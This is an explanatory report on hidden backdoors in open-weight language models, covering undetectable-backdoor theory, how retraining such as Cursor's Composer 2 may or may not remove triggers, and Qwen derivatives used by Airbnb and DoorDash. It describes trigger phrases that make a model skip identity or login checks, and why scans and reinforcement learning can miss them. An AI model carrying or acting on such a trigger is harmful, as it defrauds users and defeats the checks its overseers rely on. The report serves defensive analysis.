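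Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended the theory in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proving that deep networks can contain backdoors that even unlimited computing power can't reliably detect. Their construction requires a first layer of random weights that training never changes, and restrictions on the later layers. They note that an earlier construction covers language models but relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still far from practical.

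In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) built backdoors in ordinary image classifiers but could only conjecture that they were undetectable. They also describe a backdoor that Draguns and colleagues wrote directly into a language model's weights. Without the key, no practical search can trigger it, even with access to the weights, though an inspector might still notice that something is there. This backdoor is probably the closest existing example of what a downstream developer should worry about.

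In an October 2026 reply, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko considers attackers who try to plant such a backdoor only by adding poisoned examples to the training data. For the backdoor to work, the model must learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with as many labeled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. So if the rule is too hard for that defender to learn, the attacker can't teach it to the model either. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

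This is reassuring about outsiders who post poisoned text on the web, but less so about a supplier, which can edit the weights directly, as Draguns and colleagues did. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which a downstream developer lacks.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without first checking for germs, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this comparison for a defense that treats every model as if it might have a backdoor. Suppose a program P is supposed to add numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, pick a random number u and use P to calculate

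(x + u) + (y − u).

The random number disguises x and y, so an attacker can't arrange for the program to fail on this particular sum. Each of the three calculations fails at most 15% of the time, so the result is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

The proofs apply when the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical rule. Correct answers to a request for a secure login page don't follow such a rule, and nobody has shown how to break that request into random pieces and reassemble the answers. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves that, under its definition of defense, no practical method can work for every model in a class rich enough to hide the workings of a program. Large language models probably belong to such a class.

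Alternatively, the supplier could prove cryptographically that it ran an agreed training program. The proof would also have to cover the program's random numbers, since the second kind of backdoor changes only those. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider such a proof much harder when the customer also relies on the supplier's expertise, as anyone who uses a finished Chinese model does.

### How much a clean scan is worth

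If a scan finds a trigger, the company can confirm that it works and train against it directly, though other backdoors might remain.

A clean scan is harder to interpret. Let k be the share of plausible backdoors that resemble the ones Microsoft tested, and suppose the scanner finds 88% of those and none of the others. It would then have a 0.88k chance of finding a backdoor if there were one. If a company initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 5%, a clean scan lowers that to about 0.6% when k is 1 and about 3.9% when k is one quarter. When k is zero, it stays at 5%.

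The value of k may be fairly high for an amateur who has copied a published attack, but it could be close to zero for a capable supplier, who can scan its own model with Microsoft's published method before releasing it. Scanning is still worthwhile because it takes little compute compared with training and forces an attacker to use a less familiar design. A company should scan both the model it downloads and the one it ships, because some hidden behavior appears only after fine-tuning.

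## Cursor's Composer 2: heavy retraining of a Chinese model

Perplexity trained DeepSeek-R1 on about 40,000 prompts, nearly all of them political. Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes Cursor, retrained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 much more heavily. Anysphere says it did about three quarters of the computation that went into the finished model, Composer 2. Composer 2 would therefore be a good model for testing whether a large amount of ordinary training can remove a supplier's hidden behavior.

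### A launch that left out the base

Cursor released Composer 2 on March 19, 2026. Its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), called the model frontier-level at coding and credited the improvement to the company's first "continued pretraining run," but didn't name the base model. Cursor had a commercial reason to want its own model. As The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) points out, the company competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models.

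Within hours, an outside developer examining traffic to Cursor's servers found an internal model name that pointed to Kimi K2.5, according to an April letter to Cursor from the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026). Moonshot confirmed the connection on March 20. Its statement congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorized commercial partnership (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base," according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

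Cursor published a technical report soon afterwards that names Kimi K2.5 throughout. A later version of the launch post links to the report but still doesn't mention Kimi.

Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, came out on May 18, according to *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026). This time Cursor disclosed the base, listing "Built on Kimi K2.5" among the main features in its forum announcement. Customers could therefore look up what others had found out about the base, such as Booz Allen's tests of Kimi K2.5's code. In March, they could do so only because Cursor had left a revealing name in its traffic.

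### Two phases of training

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the retraining in detail. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which it uses about 32 billion for any one token. In the first phase, continued pretraining, Cursor resumed the text-prediction training that a supplier starts with, using a large dataset made up mostly of code. Most of this phase used passages of up to 32,000 tokens. Cursor then moved to passages of up to 256,000 tokens so that the model could handle big projects, and finished the phase with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks.

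The second phase was reinforcement learning. Cursor gave the model programming tasks in simulated versions of its own product, with the same tools that customers' agents use to edit files, search code and run commands. The model attempted each task several times, and training made the better attempts more likely. The rewards favored code that was correct and concise and followed good engineering practice. Smaller rewards and penalties covered coding style, communication and clumsy use of tools, such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Another penalty discouraged long work on easy tasks.

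The researchers also watched for odd behavior and sometimes added rewards to correct it. At one point the model began leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the command line.

All this made the model much better at Cursor's kind of work. These are scores from Cursor's own test runs:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
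| CursorBench (Cursor's internal tasks) | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (fixing bugs) | 65.1 | 73.7 |

Moonshot reported higher scores for Kimi on the two public benchmarks, 50.8 and 73.0. By Moonshot's figure, the retraining made almost no difference to bug fixing. The gain is largest on the benchmark Cursor built from its own engineers' work, which is unsurprising because the model was trained inside Cursor's product.

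Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor followed the earlier training recipe but used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Cursor also gave the model written corrections during reinforcement learning, such as suggesting a better tool after a bad choice.

### What Cursor tested before choosing Kimi

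Cursor's technical report describes three tests of possible base models. The first used questions about software libraries, the second had the model reconstruct a file after many edits, and the third measured how well it predicted Cursor's private code. The report gives results for three candidates, all Chinese: Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM-5. Kimi did best on the library questions, with 83.2% against DeepSeek's 68.9%, but DeepSeek did better on the other two tests. Cursor chose Kimi because it generally performed well and ran efficiently on the company's machines.

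None of the three tests covered security. The tests of the finished model don't cover it either; they measure such things as instruction following, code quality and how the model handles interruptions. The launch posts and the technical report describe no search for backdoors in Kimi K2.5 and no comparison of the code it writes for different customers. Cursor may have done such work privately. In their letter, the House committees asked for any backdoor tests of the Chinese models in Cursor's products, or for an explanation if there were none.

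Some of Cursor's other security measures don't test the model, though they could be mistaken for tests. The letter mentions a partnership with the security company Chainguard, announced in April, that steers AI-written code toward vetted software components. This should reduce the risk that an agent installs a malicious library, but it wouldn't stop a model from leaving out a login check in code it writes itself. The letter also notes that Cursor's systems have a SOC 2 certification, which concerns how a company protects its customers' data, not what is in a model's weights.

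### A quarter of the compute

After the discovery, Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the compute (the amount of calculation used in training) behind the final model came from the base, eWeek reported. The Decoder reported the claim as a quarter of the "pretraining," which would probably make Moonshot's share of the total even smaller, since Cursor's reinforcement learning would add to that total. The technical report doesn't give either company's total compute, so outsiders can't check the fraction.

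Write B for the compute that went into the base and M for what the modifier added. Robinson's figure means that

B / (B + M) = 1/4, so M / B = 3.

Cursor would have used three times as much compute as Moonshot. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts the company's share of that model's compute at 85%, so M / B is 85/15, or about 5.7.

This ratio has a legal use in the European Union. The EU's AI Act gives duties to the providers of general-purpose AI models, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right. Their rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute:

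M / B > 1/3.

At a ratio of 3, Composer 2 would be at nine times the threshold. A modifier reaches the threshold when it uses a third as much compute as the original model, which is a quarter of the combined total. This is easy to confuse with Robinson's figure, which is also a quarter but refers to Moonshot's share.

If Robinson is right, the July 2025 test would make Cursor the provider of the modified model wherever it offers Composer 2 in the EU, with duties limited to the modification. The guidelines give the Commission's reading of the Act, but they don't bind the courts, and the Commission can revise them. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could enforce providers' duties from August 2, 2026. The threshold only determines who has to do the paperwork, and a supplier's backdoor could still work in a model whose retraining exceeded it many times over.

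### Why compute is a poor measure of overwriting

Robinson's figure was a reasonable answer to people who suspected Cursor had put its name on somebody else's work. It measures effort, and the benchmark scores suggest the effort improved the model. It is much less informative about what remains of Kimi's behavior.

Each training step changes the weights θ according to

new θ = θ − η × (gradient of the error),

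where the gradient shows how each weight affects the error, and η is the learning rate. Calculating the gradient takes the same amount of compute whatever η is. A company that set η to zero by mistake could spend three times Moonshot's compute, truthfully report that the base accounted for only a quarter of the total, and end up with Kimi K2.5 exactly as it was. Cursor obviously did nothing like this, but the example shows that the share alone guarantees no change at all. In the Sleeper Agents replication, too, the kind of training and the learning rate mattered far more than the amount of compute.

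Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute to generate the attempts the model learns from, and generating them doesn't change any weights. According to the technical report, Cursor sent only the weight changes to the machines that generated the attempts, and after compression the changes from one step were "a handful of gigabytes." Even at half a byte per weight, the whole model would be about 520 gigabytes, so each step's changes were around 1% of that. Small changes add up over many steps, and the first phase may have moved the weights further, so we can't tell from this how far Composer 2's weights ended up from Kimi's.

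Cursor also used a penalty that, in this kind of training, usually keeps a model's answers close to those of an earlier version. The penalty makes training more stable, but it also discourages some of the drift that might gradually remove a backdoor by accident.

The way Cursor compared attempts creates a further difficulty, even if the trigger does turn up in training. Suppose the model attempts a task four times and attempt i earns the reward rᵢ. Training then strengthens or weakens each attempt according to

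Aᵢ = rᵢ − the average reward of the four.

If one of four attempts omits the login check and the reward detects it, the rewards might be 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, so the flawed attempt gets −0.75 and training makes it less likely. If the request names the payments library that triggers the backdoor and all four attempts omit the check, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0, every A is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. A backdoor that works every time is therefore harder for this method to remove than one that works some of the time.

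The reward may not penalize the flaw. Cursor rewarded correct code, and an app without a login check can pass every test if none of them covers logins. The training might then favor a flawed attempt because it is shorter.

### Why heavy retraining might still help

There is a good argument that Cursor's training is more likely than Perplexity's to have damaged a backdoor, based more on what Cursor trained the model on and how than on its share of the compute.

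A backdoor in a coding model may well have a trigger that occurs in real code. Suppose the payments library appears in one code file out of a million. A collection of 100 million files would contain it about 100 times, mostly in programs that do check whether the user has logged in. Those examples contain the trigger and show the right behavior, so continued pretraining would act on the backdoor directly, without anyone at Cursor knowing that it existed. A set of 40,000 prompts with the same frequency would have only about a 4% chance of containing the library even once, and a set about Chinese politics would have less. (Cursor hasn't published the size of its collection, so the 100 million is only for illustration.)

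Cursor's method also seems better suited to removing a backdoor by accident. During reinforcement learning, Cursor adjusted all the weights, which helped in the Sleeper Agents replication. It also never trained on the same task twice, and fresh examples seemed to help in the experiments by Zhan and colleagues. Cursor apparently changed more than the model's style. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that reinforcement learning improved the model's best result out of several attempts as well as its average, which suggests that the model learned new ways to solve problems.

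Finally, a backdoor would have had many chances to appear during training. Cursor ran the model's code in sealed environments and routed all internet traffic through a service that restricted what could go out. If Kimi had tried to send files to a strange address, the service might have blocked and recorded the attempt. The technical report describes the service as a way to prevent accidents and doesn't mention anyone searching its records for signs of a backdoor.

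The argument is much weaker for a secret string that appears in nobody's code. The string would probably never appear in training, whether Cursor used 40,000 prompts or a hundred million files, so any damage to the backdoor would have to come from side effects. In the closest published test, again by Zhan and colleagues, fine-tuning weakened the backdoors but the reinforcement learning that followed did not weaken them further, and a compute share doesn't distinguish between the two phases. But their training was far smaller than Cursor's, which might have removed a backdoor completely.

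Composer 2 is probably less likely than R1 1776 to still have a backdoor whose trigger is common in code. If the trigger is a secret string, nobody knows how much the extra training helps.

### An experiment that would test it

Cursor has already built most of what such a test would need. To find out whether more continued pretraining improves later results, it trained copies of a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B, on small, medium and large amounts of code. It then gave each copy the same short fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning. Cursor measured only the copies' coding performance.

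Researchers could repeat the procedure after planting backdoors in the Qwen model. Some triggers should be names that occur in ordinary code and others random strings, and at least one backdoor should be designed to survive fine-tuning. Another copy would get light political decensoring, as R1 1776 did. A further copy would be trained on the large amount of code at a tenth of the learning rate, to separate the effect of compute from the effect of changing the weights. After each phase, the researchers would measure the attack success rate on requests that the people doing the training had never seen.

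If heavy training works through quantity, the success rate should fall steadily from the small run to the large one for both kinds of trigger, and the low learning rate should make little difference. If it works mainly because the triggers appear in the code, the backdoors with ordinary names should fade and those with random strings should mostly survive. With 200 triggered requests per model, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 20% to 10%. They would need several backdoors of each kind, because similar-looking backdoors gave very different results in earlier experiments. A result from a model with 30 billion weights might not apply to one with a trillion.

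Testing would have to continue after training seemed finished, because some backdoors in the Sleeper Agents replication disappeared and then came back. This matters more for Composer than for most products because Cursor now also trains it on customers' reactions and releases an improved version several times a day. A clean result for one version might not hold for another released later that day.

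## Airbnb, DoorDash and Qwen: who carries the remaining risk

Cursor sells its retrained Kimi model to programmers who know they are using AI. Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese models inside their own services, where customers may not know that a model is involved, let alone which one. In 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated all three companies. Nobody can rule out a backdoor in any of these models, so somebody has to carry the remaining risk.

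### What the companies told Congress

The committees released *Beijing's AI Playbook* on November 20, 2026. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of New York and John Moolenaar of Michigan, produced the report and announced it in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). They had written to Airbnb and Anysphere in April and to DoorDash in July, and all three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The report's warnings are the chairmen's, but its figures about Airbnb's and DoorDash's models come from the companies.

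Airbnb told investigators that it runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an AI assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Bot Mutiny describes as a fine-tuned model, summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

It is hard to tell how much of its AI work Airbnb does with these models. In October 2025, chief executive Brian Chesky said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). In November 2026, Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Both statements could be true,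 since Airbnb may have moved work to American models in the intervening year, or may use Qwen for one important job among many.

DoorDash said that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. It counted a family only if computing and operating costs had reached $5,000, so all 25 together might have cost as little as $125,000, or much more. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could replace most of the others almost immediately.

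According to Quartz (2026), DoorDash's research lab had also posted that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 beat the Anthropic models the lab used to rely on and cost less. ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection into a Governance Test* reports that the committees asked for the details of such comparisons and, separately, for DoorDash's security tests.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. In the pages that Bot Mutiny's writer read, the chairmen did not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

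### Counting the models built on Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen team says people have built more than 300,000 models on Qwen, according to *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an August article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The company's figure in 2025 was 100,000. An independent count that year, in *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025), found 5,125 fine-tuned versions of Qwen on Hugging Face.

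Part of the gap probably comes from counting different things. For one popular Qwen model with 7 billion weights, Ito and Takaguchi list 207 fine-tuned versions, 578 merged ones (which combine the weights of several models) and 115 compressed ones. Together, these make 900, more than four times the number of fine-tuned versions. Alibaba's total may also include models built on other derivatives.

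None of these figures measures use. The total includes a compressed copy that a hobbyist uploads and never runs, but leaves out a private assistant that handles 80,000 exchanges a day.

### Traits that came with the base

Most companies that retrain Qwen do so to make it better at a language or a job, not to change its political answers. Those answers are therefore a good test of what ordinary retraining leaves unchanged.

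Chinese standards for public AI services help explain those answers. To pass, a service must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it is supposed to reject, and no more than 5% of a set it is supposed to answer. The standards apply to services in China, but if a developer trains a model to meet them and then publishes the weights, users in other countries also get a model trained to refuse those questions, whether or not the developer intended that.

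Ito and Takaguchi tested four Japanese derivatives of Qwen from three unnamed companies. They asked each model 300 politically sensitive questions in Chinese and counted the answers that contained stock phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model." For comparison, they asked 17 Chinese models and four of Meta's Llama models the same questions.

| Model | Answers that refused or hedged |
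|---|---|
| Chinese models (average of 17) | 40.7% |
| Japanese derivative A | 0% |
| Japanese derivative B | 0% |
| Japanese derivative C | 11% |
| Japanese derivative D | 35.7% |
| Llama models (average of 4) | 5.8% |

Derivative C called Taiwan an inseparable part of China, and derivative D called the Uyghur independence movement illegal and violent. A Japanese company is unlikely to have wanted either answer in its product. All four models had received further training on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi could not tell why only two of them had stopped refusing.

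The percentages are only a rough measure of censorship. Many of the questions ask for help with wrongdoing, such as how to use false information to win support for Uyghur independence, and a model with ordinary Western safety training might also refuse those. One Llama model refused 21.3% of the questions. A model that recites the official line without apologizing scores zero, so derivatives A and B could be less neutral than they look. But Ito and Takaguchi also read individual answers and judged that these two models had lost much of the slant.

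Japanese customers would also mostly write in Japanese, the language Colville, Yang and colleagues used in *Guided Intelligence* to question a Qwen2.5-based model from the Japanese company Abeja. When they asked about human rights in Xinjiang, the model paired the allegations with the Chinese government's denials. In one of three attempts, it described itself as developed by Alibaba Cloud and inclined to support China's official position.

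Abeja's model also changed its answer about some disputed islands depending on which name the question used. When the question used only the Japanese name, Senkaku, the model acknowledged that Japan occupied them. When the researchers added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it claimed that the islands had been Chinese territory since ancient times. One added word changed the answer, as a backdoor trigger would, but the cause is much more likely to be an accidental association in the training data than a deliberate plan.

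Some of the inherited traits may not be political. A simple emotional trick got dangerous instructions out of Abeja's model, and Qwen2.5 was also easy to trick this way. Many models from other developers have had similar weaknesses, so the weakness in Abeja's model may not have come from Qwen.

Elsewhere it is harder to tell which behavior came from the base model and which the local developer wanted. A Ugandan chatbot fine-tuned from Qwen3 repeats Beijing's preferred account of China and also softens criticism of Uganda's own government, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. A model that a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen2.5 described abuses by that country in English but called the same information unreliable in Arabic. Qwen's tendency to avoid criticizing the Chinese government may have extended to other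 governments, or the developers may have wanted their models to answer this way.

Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including original Chinese models, and found none completely free of Chinese official messaging. They asked each question only a few times and chose the questions themselves, so their results show that such traits can survive retraining but not how often they do. Even so, if retraining can leave in place a trait that anyone could find by asking about Xinjiang, a company has little reason to expect it to remove a trait that nobody knows to look for.

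### One flaw, from supplier to customer

People sometimes say a company that builds on an unverified model moves the risk downstream. That claim raises three separate questions: who gets hurt if something is wrong, who could find out, and who must answer for it.

Suppose a Chinese supplier releases a model with a hidden flaw. When a support message contains a certain odd phrase, the model acts as if the writer has passed an identity check. A software company in Texas downloads the model, fine-tunes it on help-desk conversations and sells it as a support assistant under its own name. A vacation-rental agency buys the assistant and lets it change the bank accounts where property owners receive their payments. A thief who knows the phrase writes to the agency in an owner's name and redirects a month's rent.

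| Party | How the flaw hurts it | What it can find out | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Damage to its reputation, if anyone traces the flaw | How it trained the model, and anything it planted | In practice nobody, since the free license gives no warranty |
| Software company | Lost customers, perhaps damages | Which base it used, and whatever its tests and scans find | The agency, under their contract |
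| Rental agency | It may have to repay the rent | What the software company tells it, and what its own records show | The property owner |
| Property owner | Lost rent | That the money never arrived | Nobody |

The people who lose the money are the least able to find out why. The software company is in the best position to look for the flaw, but it may lose little unless the agency can prove that the assistant was at fault.

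Customers may not learn which base model a product uses. Colville and colleagues point out that the licenses of Chinese open models don't require a company to disclose this. The agency might ask the software company where it stores customer data, get the truthful answer "in Texas," and never think to ask who trained the model.

Ito and Takaguchi list 19 Japanese models built on Qwen or DeepSeek. Six have names that mention neither, though the researchers could identify the base from public information. Some of the 19 are registered as "domestic base models" in a project backed by the Japanese government. An official who saw only that label would have no reason to look for a Chinese supplier.

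This loss of information matters most after somebody discovers the flaw. If a researcher publishes the odd phrase a year later, the software company can test its product the same day, provided it kept a record of the base model. The agency might read the same news and not realize it was affected. Information can get lost in the other direction too. The agency may blame the stolen rent on an ordinary mistake, and the software company may fix that one case without warning anyone else who uses the same base model.

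The chain is shorter at Airbnb, which customizes Qwen, runs it and deals with guests and hosts itself. So Airbnb knows that news about Qwen concerns it, whereas Cursor's customers didn't know which base model Composer 2 used until an outsider identified it. But Airbnb has no agreement with Alibaba, so it probably has nobody upstream to share the cost if Qwen causes harm.

The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials," a list of the models behind a product and where they came from. According to the same Reuters story, the Trump administration has also considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, though Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support. A bill of materials would help the rental agency more because it would come with the product. Neither measure would show whether a model has a flaw. A rule that covered only Chinese models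 would also not help a buyer when someone finds a flaw in an American one.

### The argument over renamed models

In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen warn that people can rename a model and build it into other products, "each carrying the original model's training and behavior without disclosing its origin." This can happen, but it isn't true of every derivative. Two of the four Japanese models had stopped refusing, 13 of the 19 models on the list include the base model's name in their own, and Airbnb's chief executive talked publicly about Qwen.

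The chairmen go further in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), saying that American companies are "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state." In Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, Moolenaar also claims that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities." The public evidence supports the charge of censorship and includes some worrying differences in code security, but it doesn't show that anybody planted a vulnerability.

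The chairmen also compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion program to replace. Models may be even harder to trace than that equipment, but most are easier to replace, since DoorDash could drop most of its Chinese ones almost at once. A company that needs the next version of a model is more exposed. The chairmen note that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

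Defenders of the practice see open weights as raw material that the downstream company shapes and takes responsibility for. They point out that companies can run the models on their own machines and limit what the models are allowed to do, and that nobody has proved a backdoor exists. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keep its data "separate and protected." Chinese experts quoted in the Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) call the investigation politically driven and warn that it will raise costs for American companies and consumers.

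The comparison with raw materials is reasonable as a rule about responsibility, since a company that builds a bridge must answer for the steel, wherever it came from. But the builder can accept that responsibility with some idea of the risk, because it can learn a good deal about a batch of steel by testing a few samples. A company that builds on a model mostly can't, because it learns almost nothing about the model's reply to a rare trigger from thousands of ordinary replies.

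Companies may also check a cheap model too little because they keep the savings while their customers bear part of any loss. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert, who predicts that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money. He is right about the incentive, but his prediction is too sweeping, since Airbnb at least restricts where its Chinese models run.

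### How much the limits help

According to IANS, the committees accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Moolenaar says risks remain. Both points are correct. Local hosting doesn't change what the model writes, and a public chatbot's output could include some of the model's private training data.

Limiting what a model may do can be much more effective. If the rental agency had not let its assistant change bank accounts, the thief's phrase would at worst have produced a mistaken reply. This protection works whether or not the model has a flaw, which nobody can yet determine.

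The limits have to allow for an attacker who knows the trigger. Suppose an assistant may refund up to $100 without a person's approval, and a flaw makes it pay whenever a certain phrase appears. If customers used the phrase only by accident, once in a million exchanges, a service with 80,000 exchanges a day would lose $100 about every 12 days. A thief could send the phrase 1,000 times in one day and take $100,000. Write n for the number of triggered requests in a day, m for the most the assistant can pay on each, and C for a cap on all its automatic refunds that day. Then

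daily loss ≤ the smaller of n × m and C.

The thief controls how many refunds are issued, so a limit on each refund is not enough. A daily cap of $5,000 on total refunds, enforced by ordinary software outside the model, would hold the loss to that amount each day until somebody noticed.

Such caps help much less when the harm comes from people believing what the model writes. A model that summarizes support calls may have no permissions, but employees act on its summaries. If a flaw made it leave out a safety complaint in one summary out of a million, a service producing 250,000 a day would omit one complaint about every four days. Checking a few hundred summaries a day against the original calls would probably miss the omission. A separate system that searched the calls for safety complaints would be a better defense.

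Code is even harder to contain, because limits on the model don't apply to the program it writes, which runs with its own permissions and often on another company's machines. An unverified model can be a reasonable choice for sorting support tickets under a firm cap, but it is a poor choice for writing login systems that nobody reviews.

### Whether an American base would be safer

An American open-weight model is technically just as hard to check as Qwen. Researchers who repeated the Sleeper Agents experiment planted their backdoors in Meta's Llama models, and a clean scan proves no more about Llama than about Qwen. An outsider could also poison the training data of either.

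The difference comes from how likely a backdoor seemed before anyone looked. Suppose a company puts the chance at 2% for a Chinese model and 0.5% for an American one, and that its search would catch one backdoor in ten. If it finds nothing in either model, the chances fall to about 1.8% and 0.45%. The company would still consider the Chinese model four times as likely to contain a backdoor, entirely because of its original judgment about the suppliers.

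That judgment depends partly on motive. The Chinese government might well want a way into American companies, while American suppliers have less obvious reason to sabotage their own country's businesses. But a single proven backdoor could ruin Alibaba's reputation among everyone who builds on Qwen. China's military also wants the country's open models. IANS reports that a July tender for an army cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and that some of the model families the military sought were also in use at major American companies. A supplier could give the army a copy without a backdoor, so this is only weak evidence against one. A company in China would probably be more suspicious of American models.

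Chinese and American companies also face different legal pressure. Analysts often cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist state intelligence, as Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) describes. The usual fear is that a company would have to hand over its customers' data, which matters little if Alibaba never receives any. The law would matter more if officials used it to order a change to a model before release, though no public evidence shows that they have. American agencies can also demand data in secret, but an American company has a much better chance of fighting an order in an independent court.

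The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widespread dependence on Chinese models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger." This is a reason to prefer an American base even if no Chinese model has a backdoor. It applies more strongly to a country where many companies need the next Chinese release than to a single company that has kept the model files and can switch quickly.

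The difference in recourse is smaller than it may seem. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has the same license as Qwen3, so neither comes with a warranty. An American court or committee could more easily make OpenAI produce its training records, which would help establish what went wrong. But to get compensation, the company would probably need a contract in which the supplier accepts some liability, whichever country the model comes from.
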